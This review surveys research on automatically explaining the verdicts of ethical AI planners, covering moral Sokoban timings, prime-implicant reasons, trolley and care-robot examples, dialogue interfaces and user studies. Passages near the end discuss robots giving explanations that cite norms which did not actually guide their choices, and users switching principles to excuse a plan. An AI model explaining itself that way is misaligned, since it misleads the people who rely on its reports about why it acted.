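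Benninger tested the method on a moral version of Sokoban, a computer game in which the player pushes crates onto marked squares. He added a cat, which dies if the player or a crate moves onto its square, and a train, which crashes if a crate is on the track when it passes. Every action costs 1. In the third of his four problems, ordinary A* finds a 5-action plan that kills the cat, while the permissible plan takes 22 actions. The fourth problem is the same except that a train crashes at the first time step whatever the player does.

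The search times below cover runs with and without a heuristic that estimates the distance to the goal:

| Method | Problem 3 | Problem 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A*, which ignores harm | up to 0.003 seconds | up to 0.003 seconds |
| Full moral cost for every state | over an hour | over an hour |
| The same, but stopping at the first avoidable harm | 0.25 to 0.32 seconds | over an hour |
| Penalty for every bad fact, whatever its cause | 0.17 to 0.21 seconds | 744 to 775 seconds |
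| No penalty, only a check of finished plans | 0.22 to 0.63 seconds | 809 to 851 seconds |

Every method that found a permissible plan returned one with 22 actions. Problem 4 took far longer than Problem 3 because its permissible plan ends with a crash that the player can't prevent, and the program has to confirm that no partial plan would have avoided it. In Problem 3, the permissible plan ends without any harm, so there is nothing to check. A plan with 22 actions has 2²² = 4,194,304 partial plans. The slower methods calculate the moral cost at every step, which means checking at least 8,388,606.

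Rejecting a bad plan is usually quick. The program first tries the partial plan in which the player does nothing, and since the cat would still be alive, it needs no further checks. This is why checking only finished plans worked so well, even with thousands of candidates to reject in Problem 4. An extra call to a planner might also help. If the planner showed that no sequence of actions could have prevented the crash, then no partial plan could have prevented it either, and the program could skip the 4 million checks.

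The heuristic barely sped up the search, and in Problems 3 and 4 it led to more rejected candidates. It doesn't account for morality, so it favors plans that run over the cat because they are shorter. Each time the program rejects such a plan, the search soon produces a nearly identical one, for example with a pause before the cat dies.

Compilation might avoid this. If *produced_deadcat* must be false at the end and nothing can bring the cat back, a planner can often detect that the goal is unreachable as soon as the cat dies and discard every continuation. The marker for the unavoidable crash would stay false because no action causes the crash directly, so Problem 4 should be about as easy as Problem 3. However, the marker would also stay false if the player caused a crash by leaving a crate on the track, as happens in the shortest plan for Benninger's first problem, so the planner could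 accept such a plan. Nobody has compared the two approaches on the same problems.

The stricter test also has a weakness, because its verdict can depend on how the modeller names the actions. In one of Benninger's examples, a crate is on the track when the game starts. The player takes two steps to the right and pushes a different crate up onto the goal, and the train then hits the crate on the track.

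Suppose the actions are "move right" and "push up". If the player skips the first step, the remaining actions still take him to the crate on the track and push it out of the way. A partial plan would have prevented the crash, so the whole plan is impermissible. Now suppose that each action names its squares, as in "move from square 2 to square 3". If the player skips the first step, he is on the wrong square for the remaining actions, so the simulation skips them too. The crash happens anyway, so the same plan is now permissible.

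Benninger considers the second verdict a mistake and rewrote the model to get the first. But it seems harsh to hold the player responsible for a crash just because a fragment of his plan would have prevented it by accident. The rewrite also increased the time Fast Downward needed to translate the small example into its internal form from 0.07 to 32.9 seconds, and the harder problems would have taken several hours. Benninger therefore ran all his tests on the original model, although he did not fully trust its verdicts.

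## Extracting the reasons and wording the explanation

The railway conductor asked why he should refrain rather than pull the lever, and the system now has a plan for each option. Under do-no-harm, refraining is permissible and pulling is not. Each principle is a logical formula made up of statements such as Bad(*pull*) or Caused(*1willdie*), and a plan is permissible if the formula is true of it. To explain the verdicts, the system looks for the parts of the formula that decided them.

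Lindner and Möllney search for the smallest parts of the formula that settle the verdict or could overturn it. They considered printing the whole formula, but found that even for their symmetric trolley case, with one person on each track, the explanation would have to report eight statements and the connections between them.

In her bachelor's thesis, *Berechnung von Gründen unter verschiedenen ethischen Prinzipien* ("Computing reasons under various ethical principles"), Katrin Möllney (2019) first worked out by hand what a good reason would look like for each of five principles. She decided not to build the software this way because every new principle would have needed its own analysis. Searching through the formula works for any principle, since the software already contains the formula it needs to reach its verdict.

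### Prime implicants and prime implicates

Lindner and Möllney introduce the two logical notions they need with a small formula, in which ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or":

φ = (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₃)

Suppose x₁ stands for "there is hot water", x₂ for "there is tea" and x₃ for "there is coffee". The formula is then true whenever somebody can make a hot drink.

A prime implicant is a combination of statements that guarantees that the formula is true and contains no unnecessary statements. In the hot drink example, water and tea form one prime implicant, and water and coffee form the other. Water, tea and coffee together also guarantee a hot drink, but they aren't a prime implicant, because either the tea or the coffee could be left out.

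A prime implicate is a smallest "or" statement that must hold whenever the formula is true. This formula has two, x₁ and (x₂ ∨ x₃). They mean that making a hot drink requires water and at least one of tea and coffee.

A sufficient reason for a verdict is a prime implicant that is true in the actual situation, and a necessary reason comes from a prime implicate. If the kitchen has water and tea but no coffee, the sufficient reason is "water and tea". The necessary reasons are "water" and "tea or coffee", and since there is no coffee, the second reduces to "tea".

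The 2019 program finds the reasons in five steps:

1. If the plan is impermissible, the program negates the principle's formula, so that it always has a true formula to explain.
2. A SAT solver, a standard tool for logic puzzles, lists every combination of truth values that makes the formula true.
3. A second check discards combinations that make no sense, such as an action that is both good and bad.
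4. The program shrinks the remaining combinations to their smallest sufficient parts, which are the prime implicants, and keeps the ones that hold in the actual situation as sufficient reasons.
5. For the necessary reasons, it finds the prime implicants of the opposite formula and negates them, which gives the prime implicates.

### One good action and two bad ones

*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* applies this to a plan with three actions, of which a₁ is good and a₂ and a₃ are bad. We might imagine that a care robot cooks Frank's dinner, lies to him and steals a newspaper from his neighbour. Deontology permits the plan only if this formula is true:

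¬Bad(a₁) ∧ ¬Bad(a₂) ∧ ¬Bad(a₃)

A single bad action makes the plan impermissible, so there are three possible sufficient reasons: Bad(a₁), Bad(a₂) and Bad(a₃). The system discards Bad(a₁), since cooking isn't bad, and keeps the other two. It could truthfully answer that the plan is impermissible because lying is bad, but a user who then removed only the lie would still have an impermissible plan.

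To find out what has to change, the system computes a minimal hitting set, which contains at least one statement from every sufficient reason and no redundant statements. Here that set is {Bad(a₂), Bad(a₃)}, which is the necessary reason. The system can then report that the plan is bad because a₂ and a₃ are bad, which suggests removing both.

The "and" in that sentence is slightly misleading, because the verdict requires only that at least one of the two actions is bad. The necessary reason is therefore Bad(a₂) ∨ Bad(a₃). An "or" statement is false only when both halves are false, so the user has to remove both actions.

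### Why "death is bad" is left out

In the symmetric trolley case, a trolley is heading for person 1, and pulling the lever would send it towards person 2. Suppose the bystander refrains. Person 1 then dies (D1) and person 2 survives (S2). Do-no-harm permits refraining if neither outcome is both bad and caused by it:

(¬Bad(D1) ∨ ¬Caused(D1)) ∧ (¬Bad(S2) ∨ ¬Caused(S2))

The full formula has two more conditions, about person 1 surviving and person 2 dying, but neither event happens, so refraining can't have caused them. Lindner and Möllney also build their model so that refraining never causes anything.

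The formula has four prime implicants. (The paper misprints two of them, which are correct here.)

| Prime implicant | True if the bystander refrains? |
|---|---|
| ¬Caused(D1) ∧ ¬Caused(S2) | yes |
| ¬Caused(D1) ∧ ¬Bad(S2) | yes |
| ¬Bad(D1) ∧ ¬Caused(S2) | no |
| ¬Bad(D1) ∧ ¬Bad(S2) | no |

The last two fail because person 1's death is bad. This leaves two sufficient reasons. In words, refraining is permissible because it causes neither person 1's death nor person 2's survival, or because it doesn't cause the death and the survival isn't bad.

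The prime implicates are the two bracketed halves of the formula. The first is ¬Bad(D1) ∨ ¬Caused(D1). A literal explanation would be that refraining would have been impermissible if the death of person 1 had been bad and refraining had caused it. Lindner and Möllney find this correct but strange, since the death is already bad and only the causation would have to change. They therefore drop ¬Bad(D1), which is false, and keep ¬Caused(D1) as the necessary reason. They keep both parts of the second prime implicate, because the survival of person 2 is neither bad nor caused, and both would have to change before it counted against refraining.

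The badness of a death can be part of the reason an action is impermissible. Pulling the lever is impermissible for one sufficient reason, Bad(D2) ∧ Caused(D2), where D2 is the death of person 2. Each half is also a necessary reason, because the verdict would change if the death were not bad or if pulling the lever didn't cause it.

The 2019 paper obtains necessary reasons by trimming prime implicates, while the 2022 paper uses hitting sets. The two methods should give the same result as long as the program removes any reason that contains a smaller one. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021), which is about programs that sort cases into classes, links the methods mathematically by showing that if all the sufficient reasons for a decision are combined into a single formula, its prime implicates are exactly the minimal hitting sets of those reasons.

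Researchers who study such classifiers often call necessary reasons "contrastive explanations", meaning the smallest changes that would reverse a decision. The contrastive explanations the conductor receives are different because they involve an alternative that a user has suggested. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) illustrates the use of necessary reasons with Luna, a made-up applicant whom a classifier admits to an academic programme. All four sufficient reasons for admitting her include the fact that she comes from a rich hometown, so her hometown is a necessary reason. This exposes a bias that a reader might have missed in a single sufficient reason listing her exam result, grades and hometown.

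### Necessary parts of sufficient reasons

In the symmetric case, refraining has two sufficient and two necessary reasons, so the system has to choose which to print. Lindner and Möllney propose a third type of reason, a necessary reason that is also part of a sufficient one. They base it on the philosopher J. L. Mackie's INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is unnecessary but sufficient.

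For each necessary reason, the program checks whether all its statements appear together in some sufficient reason. Only ¬Caused(D1) passes. The other necessary reason, ¬Caused(S2) ∨ ¬Bad(S2), fails because each sufficient reason contains only one of its two statements. The resulting explanation is that refraining is permissible because it doesn't cause the death of person 1. This explanation is short and leaves out the odd remark about survival.

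Under deontology, the only reason is ¬Bad(*refrain*). It is sufficient by itself, so it is not an "insufficient part" of anything. Lindner and Möllney didn't want to exclude such an obvious reason, so their program also accepts necessary reasons that are sufficient on their own.

### When one reason would have been enough

Some verdicts have no reason of this third type. Suppose that pulling the lever kills both people. Either death is enough to make pulling impermissible, so there are two sufficient reasons:

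- Bad(D1) ∧ Caused(D1)
- Bad(D2) ∧ Caused(D2)

Philosophers call this overdetermination. Every necessary reason now has to mention both deaths, because removing one would leave the other:

- Bad(D1) ∨ Bad(D2)
- Caused(D1) ∨ Caused(D2)
- Bad(D1) ∨ Caused(D2)
- Caused(D1) ∨ Bad(D2)

No sufficient reason contains both statements from any of these four. The same is true of the robot that lies and steals. Lindner and Möllney conclude that the software must be able to fall back on the other two types of reason.

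The gap arises partly because they require a reason to be necessary for the verdict, which is a stricter test than Mackie's. Mackie required a part to be necessary only within its own sufficient condition. In his best-known example, a short circuit counts as a cause of a house fire even though something else could have started the fire. By his test, Caused(D1) would count as a reason in the case with two deaths, because the badness of the death is not sufficient without it. The system would then always have a short explanation to print, but it could again lead a user to fix one problem and overlook the other.

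### Putting two verdicts into one sentence

For the conductor's question, the 2022 system extracts ¬Caused(*5willdie*) as the reason refraining is permissible and Caused(*1willdie*) as the reason pulling is not. It then takes the set difference, removing any statement the two reasons share. It combines the remaining statements with the actions in each plan, the verdicts and the name of the principle.

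In this case the reasons have nothing in common, so both remain. The printed answer starts with the original plan, in which the man refrains. Do-no-harm permits this because his action doesn't cause the deaths of the five. The answer then gives the alternative, pulling the lever, which the principle forbids because he would cause the one person's death.

Taken literally, the extraction method gives more reasons than these. In the 2022 model, *refrain* has *done* as an effect, so it counts as causing the choice to be made. If the modeller had labelled *done* as bad, refraining would have been impermissible. So "It is not bad that the choice is made" is also a necessary reason, and it passes the test for being part of a sufficient reason. For pulling, Bad(*1willdie*) is a necessary reason, just as Caused(*1willdie*) is.

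The paper gives no rule for choosing among these reasons. Keeping only the necessary reasons that are entirely about causation would reproduce its choices under do-no-harm. This would make sense for planning, because a different plan can change what the agent causes but not what the modeller has labelled as bad.

The set difference matters more when the plans share a fault. In another made-up case, the robot lies to Frank in the original plan, and lies and steals in the alternative. The reasons are {Bad(lie)} and {Bad(lie), Bad(steal)}. Subtraction leaves only the theft for the alternative, which correctly shows what the user's suggestion would make worse, but it leaves nothing to explain why the original plan is impermissible. A safer design would keep the full reason next to each verdict and use the difference only to highlight what has changed.

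The conductor may still find the answer unsatisfying. He was puzzled that the system would let five people die rather than one, and the reasons don't include a comparison of those numbers because do-no-harm doesn't depend on one. They do show that pulling would be permissible only if it didn't cause the man's death. They don't show whether this is possible, but the planner has already established that every plan with the pull causes that death.

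### How many reasons there can be

The number of sufficient reasons can grow exponentially. Under the do-no-harm principle, for example, a plan is permissible only if every fact in its final state is either not bad or not caused by the plan. When a fact is neither bad nor caused by the plan, a sufficient reason can use either condition, so each such fact doubles the number of sufficient reasons. Thirty such facts produce more than a billion sufficient reasons, but each fact adds only one necessary reason.

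Impermissible plans, unlike permissible ones, can have far more necessary reasons than sufficient ones. A plan that causes ten harms has ten sufficient reasons, one per harm, but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 necessary reasons, because each necessary reason includes, for every harm, either that it is bad or that the plan causes it.

Möllney ran into this with a small model. Terrorists have hijacked a plane with 100 passengers and threaten to fly it into a building with 500 people inside. The government can shoot the plane down over a desert or refrain, and the passengers die either way. Besides double effect, she tested the Pareto principle, which permits an action unless another action dominates it, roughly by being better in some respect and worse in none. Her program produced these numbers of reasons:

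| Action and principle | Verdict | Sufficient reasons | Necessary reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot, double effect | permissible | 2 | 12 |
| Refrain, double effect | impermissible | 9 | 3 |
| Shoot, Pareto | permissible | 4 | 16 |

Eight of the nine reasons against refraining come from a single condition, that the agent must intend something good. Refraining has three outcomes, and each is neither intended nor good. Choosing one of these two failures for each outcome gives 2³ = 8 reasons, which all have much the same meaning.

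A system that picked one reason at random might give an unhelpful one. Möllney notes that one of the twelve necessary reasons for shooting is that the passengers' deaths are not the means of saving the building. Another is that their deaths are not the means of saving the 500 people, which is much closer to what a listener would want to know.

Long lists also take time to compute. In 2019, Lindner and Möllney's program explained the do-no-harm verdict on refraining very quickly, but it took several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer to explain the double-effect verdict for the same case. They judged the program unsuitable for real-time use and attributed the delay to listing every prime implicant, although finding even one is a hard problem.

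Better algorithms could help, especially if the system needs only one kind of reason. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) finds that computing a sufficient reason takes more calls to a logic solver than computing a necessary one. For a broad class of formulas, Darwiche and Ji offer an algorithm that lists all the shortest necessary reasons in time polynomial in the length of the list. Finding even one shortest sufficient reason is hard for the same class, although their algorithm for this task was fairly quick in tests.

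### Reasons that assume the principle

All these reasons use the principle's terms and assume that the principle is correct. If the system explains that pulling is impermissible because it causes the death of person 2, a listener may ask why that makes it impermissible. Lindner and Möllney raise this question and leave it open. The system could state the principle first, for example "A plan must not cause anything bad". The listener would then understand how the reason supports the verdict, but would still have no argument for accepting the principle.

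Möllney found that many of her program's reasons were hard to follow for anyone who didn't know both the model and the principle, and leaving out obvious facts makes this slightly worse. If a reason includes only causation, for instance, the listener has to infer whether the outcome was bad. This is obvious for a death, but it would not be for "refraining does not cause valve 3 to close".

Even a listener who accepts the principle may find the reason inappropriate. Lindner and Möllney borrow the philosopher Michael Stocker's example of visiting a friend in hospital. It would be odd to tell the friend "I am visiting you because visiting is not bad" or "because it does no harm". The friend would hope to hear that the visitor cares about him. A formula that only tests whether the visit is permissible doesn't contain that reason, so no search through it could find the reason.

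### Another way to turn rules into sentences

Neither paper describes in detail how the system turns a formula into English. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, by Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, concentrates on this step. In their example, a robot shops for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one of them. It has a rule to leave the shop with everything the person wants and a more important rule against shoplifting, so it buys only the glasses.

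The rules are formulas in temporal logic. Translated word for word, the rule against shoplifting contains the phrase "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing". The program of Kasenberg and colleagues rearranges it before translating:

1. It moves "not" to the front, so that it will negate the main verb.
2. It picks an action as the main verb, in this case leaving the store.
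3. It attaches the other conditions with "while" and "which".
4. It replaces the logical variable with "anything".

The robot can then tell the user that it "must not leave the store while holding anything which I have not bought". Templates turn such clauses into answers. When a user asks why the robot didn't leave with both items, the program constructs an alternative plan in which the robot does, and checks which rules that plan would break. The robot replies that it could have done so but would have broken more important rules. If the user asks further, the robot names the rule and adds that shoplifting the glasses is worse than leaving without the watch.

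The 2022 system and Kasenberg and colleagues' shopping robot both answer a why-question by constructing an alternative. The 2022 system compares two verdicts under a single principle, while the robot has ranked rules and can explain why one violation is worse than another. The robot can also report a tie, such as when buying the watch instead of the glasses would have been equally good. It doesn't explain why shoplifting is wrong, so its explanations are based on rules it takes as given, just as the explanations in the conductor example are based on do-no-harm.

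The translation covers only a small part of the logic. It excludes statements with "or", although Kasenberg and colleagues expect that these would be fairly easy to add. Without them, the translation couldn't express the necessary reasons for an overdetermined verdict, such as "the plan causes the death of person 1 or of person 2".

Kasenberg and colleagues tested the wording on 89 people recruited online, who each read five short conversations with the robot. One version used the full method, another translated the formulas word for word, and a third gave only vague answers such as "The alternative was impossible". Readers of the full version agreed more strongly that they understood what the robot was trying to communicate and how it made decisions. They also trusted the robot more than readers of the word-for-word version did, but the difference in trust between the full and vague versions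 was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). Participants rated their own understanding, and both comparison versions were weak, so the test mainly shows that readers prefer ordinary English to translated logic.

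## Running the dialogue with a user

In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, the railway conductor isn't satisfied with the answer under do-no-harm, which permits him to refrain and forbids him to pull the lever. He asks again why he should refrain rather than pull the lever, and this time he selects utilitarianism.

The system again looks for a plan that includes pulling the lever, but now utilitarianism has to permit the plan. It finds one, because pulling the lever leads to the best state the conductor can reach. The new answer repeats that he could refrain, which do-no-harm permits, and adds that he could pull the lever, which utilitarianism permits because "five saved lives is better than one saved life". The conductor agrees and decides to pull the lever.

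The second answer is a poor comparison because it judges each plan by a different principle. The four verdicts are:

| | Do-no-harm | Utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | permissible | impermissible |
| Pull | impermissible | permissible |

The answer's verdict on refraining comes from the first column and its verdict on pulling from the second, so both plans come out as permissible. But the conductor asked about utilitarianism, which forbids him to refrain. The mixture may be an oversight, since the explanations in the 2022 experiment use the same principle for both options. One merit of the mixture is that it pairs each plan with the principle the planner used to make it, but to compare the plans, the conductor needs both verdicts from one column.

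### A tree of restricted models

Krarup and colleagues treat explanation as a conversation, partly because people find it hard to understand a decision from a single justification. They call the process plan negotiation. At stage i, the planner solves the model Π × φᵢ, where φᵢ is the set of constraints in force and φ₀ is empty. The user studies the resulting plan and then either stops or chooses a new set, φᵢ₊₁. Users may change their minds during the process about what the actions do or what a good plan looks like, but the planner's model and abilities stay the same.

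The new set may keep or drop the old constraints. The restricted models therefore form a tree rooted at the original model, and the user can go back to any of them.

Adding constraints to the latest model helps users who can't say everything they want at once. In the warehouse example, a user might think a pallet took too long to get from one shelf to another. The system has no single question about the time between two actions, but the user can add constraints that bring the actions closer together and decide along the way how long is too long.

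Going back to an earlier model is useful because an early constraint can lower the quality of later plans. When Krarup and colleagues tested cumulative questions, a single constraint usually caused most of the loss in plan quality, and later plans rarely recovered. A user who only added constraints to the latest model would be stuck with that loss.

In his second question, the conductor keeps his suggestion, the pull, but replaces the do-no-harm principle with utilitarianism. If he had kept do-no-harm as well, no plan could have satisfied all his constraints. An interface for moral questions should therefore let users keep their suggestion and change only the principle.

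### Choosing and naming the principle

In the 2022 system, the user selects the principle for each question, so people can judge a plan by standards they accept or find out what a principle they don't hold would permit. But the planner was already following do-no-harm before the conductor asked anything, and the example doesn't explain who chose that initial principle. A railway company might reasonably want to choose it, since the company is accountable for deaths on either track. In the framework by Kolker and colleagues, the people responsible for a system rank the moral theories in advance.

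The 2022 paper has a less comfortable example. Frank, a retired jewel thief in the film, plans a heist with his robot to impress Jennifer, the woman he loves. The principle Frank subscribes to permits the plan because impressing Jennifer has the highest utility. He has doubts and asks why they are staging a heist rather than buying her flowers. Frank both chooses the principle and hopes to gain from the plan, and the people he would rob have no say in it.

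Whoever chooses the principle, the answer should make clear which one it uses. The conductor's answers name the principle, but the 2020 paper's sentence about lying to Frank does not. If the answer doesn't name the principle, "impermissible" sounds like a final judgment, even though another principle might permit the plan. The name won't help a user who has never heard of deontology, and the 2022 paper suggests that the explanation may have to describe the principle if it is complicated. Double effect, for example, has several conditions. A user who reads that a plan fails because its final state is worth less than zero needs to know that one of them concerns the final state's value.

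### How much to show

The system can print one reason for a verdict or all of them. A single reason is quick to read, but the user may fix that fault and overlook another. A full list can be too long to print.

A compromise is to start with a short answer and give details on request. *Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021) does this with Kasenberg and colleagues' shopping robot. The robot first gives a short answer about why it didn't leave with both items. The user can then ask how it would have done so, which rules it would have broken and why that would have been worse. The software stores the comparison behind the first answer, so it doesn't have to redo the comparison for each follow-up.

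Arnold and colleagues chose short first answers because people often have little time. Somebody in a hospital corridor, for example, can't wait for a full audit of a robot's decision. The drawback is that users have to know what to ask. The software accepts only certain forms of question, doesn't track what the user already understands, and gives explanations only when asked.

Another choice is whether to show the user the alternative plan or only the verdict on it. For the conductor this hardly matters, because each plan has one action. In a longer plan, the planner may follow the user's suggestion in a harmful way the user never intended. A verdict of "impermissible" alone would hide this, and the user might give up a good idea.

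Users may also want to see different things depending on how well they know the system. When engineers introduced planning to automate drilling, users at first asked mostly about the model as a whole, to check that it was correct. Krarup and colleagues report that users asked about particular actions more often once they trusted the model. By analogy, new users of an ethical planner might want to see the table of moral values before they ask about any plan.

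### The 2021 interface and its trial

The framework of Krarup and colleagues shows the alternative plan in full. Before each question, the user selects one of the models in the tree. The window displays the old and new plans side by side and marks the differences by colour:

- blue for actions that are the same in both plans
- yellow for actions that appear only in the new plan
- green for actions that now happen at a different time
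- red for actions that the new plan leaves out

The user can also compare the costs of the two plans and read a report from a separate program that checks the new plan against the original model.

For moral questions, these colours could draw attention to the wrong things. If the robot begs Frank instead of lying to him, and this moves ten household chores by a few minutes, the window shows ten green lines, one yellow and one red. The colours depend on whether an action has changed and don't show which change matters morally.

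To test the interface, Krarup and colleagues recruited 20 volunteers aged 23 to 43, mostly students, engineers, software developers and academics. They asked the volunteers to imagine working in the warehouse and to question its plan until they felt they understood it or no longer found the framework useful. The study was about plans in general and had no ethical content. Ten randomly chosen people used the full interface. The other ten also saw the alternative plan next to the original, but without the colours or the highlighted costs.

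Afterwards, everyone filled in the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a standard questionnaire in which people rate statements about an explanation from 1 to 5.

| | Full interface | No highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 24.2 minutes | 21.1 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Median rating | 4 ("somewhat agree") | 3 ("neutral") |

Krarup and colleagues found a highly significant difference in satisfaction (t = 5.57, p ≈ 0.0000001). But with two groups of ten people, that t-value would give a p-value of about 0.00003, more than 200 times larger. The published p-value makes sense only if the test counted every answer as a separate observation. Because one person's answers tend to be similar, counting them separately exaggerates the certainty. The paper also describes the scale as running from 1 for "strongly agree" to 5 for "strongly disagree", which would reverse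 the result, but the participants' comments suggest that this is a mistake.

Even if the difference is real, it only shows an effect of the highlighting. Both groups could ask contrastive questions and see alternative plans, so the study can't show whether the dialogue itself helps. The questionnaire also measured how satisfied people felt, which may differ from how well they understood the plan.

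The comments from the first group are more useful for the design of an ethical system. Participants liked being able to compare plans, but several also wanted reasons. One expected "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else", and another wanted the explanation "in the format of a sentence". The ethical version provides both, at least for the moral side of a decision.

### When to stop

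In both the 2021 and the 2022 system, the user decides when the conversation is over. The 2022 paper gives two reasons for stopping: the user understands the ethics of the plan well enough, or has found a plan that meets their moral standards. Krarup and colleagues distinguish four possible outcomes:

- The user accepts the last plan.
- The user decides that the original plan was right after all.
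- The user settles on a plan from somewhere in between.
- The user rejects every plan the system has produced.

The system can't tell which of these has happened because it doesn't know what the user thinks. Krarup and colleagues expected that users would usually find a plan they could accept, and they write that participants converged quickly on the plans they wanted. However, they did not track why participants stopped, so this claim has little support.

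Rejecting every plan needn't be a failure when the question is moral. If the conductor disagrees with the moral values in the model, more questions won't help, and he is right to stop.

An outside deadline may also limit the dialogue. The volunteers spent over 20 minutes on a plan of about a dozen actions, but the conductor has a train approaching the junction. This kind of dialogue is better suited to reviewing plans in advance or examining decisions afterwards than to making decisions in an emergency.

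### Switching principles until one fits

One objection to letting users choose the principle is that they can keep switching until one permits the plan they wanted all along. The conductor's conversation follows this pattern, since he dislikes the first answer, changes the principle, gets permission and acts on it.

Krarup and colleagues point out that for every valid plan, some series of constraints rules out all the others. A persistent user can therefore steer the planner to any plan the model allows. The only check on this is the ethical verdict, which the user also controls.

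How much this matters depends on the case. Each of the conductor's options satisfies two of the three principles in the 2022 system, so he can find support for whichever he prefers. On the footbridge, only utilitarianism would permit pushing the man. Some plans fail under all three principles. Suppose Frank's robot steals a neighbour's newspaper although Frank's own copy is lying on the doormat. The theft is bad in itself, it causes a bad outcome, and a better outcome was possible. Switching principles would not help unless somebody added a more lenient one.

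A defender of the system can reply, with some force, that it exposes a choice that would otherwise stay hidden. Any planner that gives moral advice relies on some standard, and without the dialogue the conductor might never have learned that his planner followed do-no-harm, or that this was why it would let five people die. He was also puzzled by the five deaths before he saw a utilitarian verdict, so he may have been looking for the principle he already held rather than an excuse.

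But the dialogue reveals the choice only to the person who makes it, not to the man on the side track or anyone else who might object. The printed answer also weakens the reply, because someone who read only the conductor's second answer would see two permissible plans and would not learn that do-no-harm forbids the one he carried out. Even a complete record would show only which principle he relied on, not why he was entitled to prefer it. If each answer names one principle and applies it to both plans, the reply does answer the charge that the system conceals a moral choice, but it doesn't show that the choice was a good one.

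Arnold and colleagues designed a dialogue feature to help people understand and correct a robot, but it would also help users explore a principle without adopting it. A user can say "suppose you didn't have to" follow a certain rule, and the robot works out what it would have done and which of its rules it would have broken. Its actual rules stay the same until the user says "make it so". The user can also ask at any time which rules the robot follows and which it has broken.

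This would make a switch easier to notice but wouldn't prevent one, because the robot in the sample dialogues agrees to every change. Elsewhere, Arnold and colleagues imagine a patrol robot explaining that only an authorised city official could redirect it. If a similar limit applied to principles, anyone could ask what utilitarianism permits, but only certain people could act on the answer. Arnold and colleagues also call for more work on who should be able to challenge a robot's explanations, and mention patients under stress and people with dementia as needing particular care.

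### Whether the explanation must match how the planner chose

A user can also choose a principle that played no part in the original plan. The 2020 system's planner looks for a plan without considering ethics, and the system applies a principle only when somebody asks a question. Suppose the robot begs Frank to exercise because the planner happened to find that plan first. Frank's daughter asks about the plan under deontology and reads that begging is permissible because it is not bad. This is true, but she could easily conclude that the robot avoids lying, when it will lie the next day if the planner first finds a plan that involves lying.

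Arnold and colleagues think that a social robot's explanations must accurately reflect how it reached its decision. If a robot cites a norm that did not guide its behaviour, they consider the explanation "crass and manipulative". They also distinguish explaining an action from justifying it, and warn that people could use the language of justification to rationalise whatever a robot did.

One of their examples shows why the difference matters. A robot with a low battery stays where it is because a child is blocking its charging station and it might hit the child. A second robot might stop only because it can't find a free path. Both robots would stand still, and "I must not hurt children" would sound equally plausible as an explanation from either. But only the first would keep its distance from a child standing beside the path.

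In *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, a review of causal explanation in robotics, Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) set a lower standard, which is that a robot's explanation should help a person form an accurate idea of its plan, but the person need not understand the policy behind it. They classify the 2021 method as a counterfactual explanation, given after the event, of what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. They also warn that an explanation in the robot's own terms can amount to a soliloquy, useful only to listeners who already know the robot's internal model.

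This lower standard may be enough for a question about warehouse shelves. But a person who asks a moral question often also wants to know whether they can trust the robot in the next case. That depends on what guides the robot's decisions, so the stricter view seems right for moral explanations.

The contrastive method meets part of the stricter standard. Marfil and colleagues also discuss a technique that uses a simpler model in place of a robot's opaque controller to suggest what would have led to a different action. Its explanations can be wrong wherever the simpler model differs from the controller. The contrastive method avoids this problem because the same planner produces both plans, so what the user learns about them is correct according to the planner's model. The user may still draw a false conclusion about why the planner chose the first plan.

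Whether that conclusion is false depends on how the organisation has set up the planner:

- **The planner ignores ethics.** The explanation is then an assessment of the plan. It can truthfully state that the lie is bad under deontology, but it can't explain why the robot lied.
- **The planner follows the principle that the answer cites.** This is the conductor's situation in his first question. Do-no-harm really did rule out pulling the lever, so the explanation gives the actual reason.
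- **The planner follows a different principle.** This is his situation in the second question. Utilitarianism had no part in the original advice to refrain, and an answer that judged refraining by utilitarianism would need to make that clear.

The cited principle may not fully explain a planner's choice, even if the planner follows it. Deontology permits both pulling and refraining, so if a deontological planner returns "pull", the fact that pulling is not bad explains only why the plan was allowed. The planner may have selected pulling over refraining because of its search order.

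The shopping robot does better here because its planner chooses by comparing how badly each plan would break its rules. It cites the standard that decided its choice, even if it had not considered the user's alternative before the user asked. Arnold and colleagues accept this as a good approximation of the robot's reasoning. They therefore require the robot to cite the standard it actually used, but not to retrace every step of its search.

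Faithfulness will matter even more if robots start learning from their own explanations. Marfil and colleagues want robots to store explanations that people have confirmed and use them to improve later behaviour. They also write that the questioning in the 2021 method teaches the robot about the user's preferences, but Krarup and colleagues explicitly leave out learning by the planner. If a robot did learn this way, a principle that a user picked to excuse one plan could shape the next.

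## Testing whether people understand the explanations

If an explanation of a robot's ethics works, readers should be able to predict what the robot will judge permissible in a new case. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* tests this in an online experiment with the two trolley cases. Participants read the robot's verdict on the lever case and an explanation, then predicted its verdict on the footbridge case, where the only way to save the five is to push a man onto the track.

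The researchers recruited 300 people and used six explanations, two each for deontology, do-no-harm and utilitarianism. For each principle, one explanation covered only the robot's plan, and the other, the contrastive version, also covered the alternative. Participants predicted the robot's verdict on the footbridge by rating four options.

The ratings showed that people who had read about different principles clearly favoured different options. An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the spread within them, gave F(6, 944) = 33.452 for the interaction between option and principle. Chance alone would produce an F of around 1. The clear differences were between the utilitarian explanations and the other two kinds, as one would hope, because utilitarianism permits pushing the man, while deontology and do-no-harm both forbid it.

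Contrastive explanations, however, had no significant advantage over the shorter ones. The two comparisons closest to significance had p-values of .07 and .065, just above the usual threshold of .05. This is disappointing because the method is built around contrastive questions.

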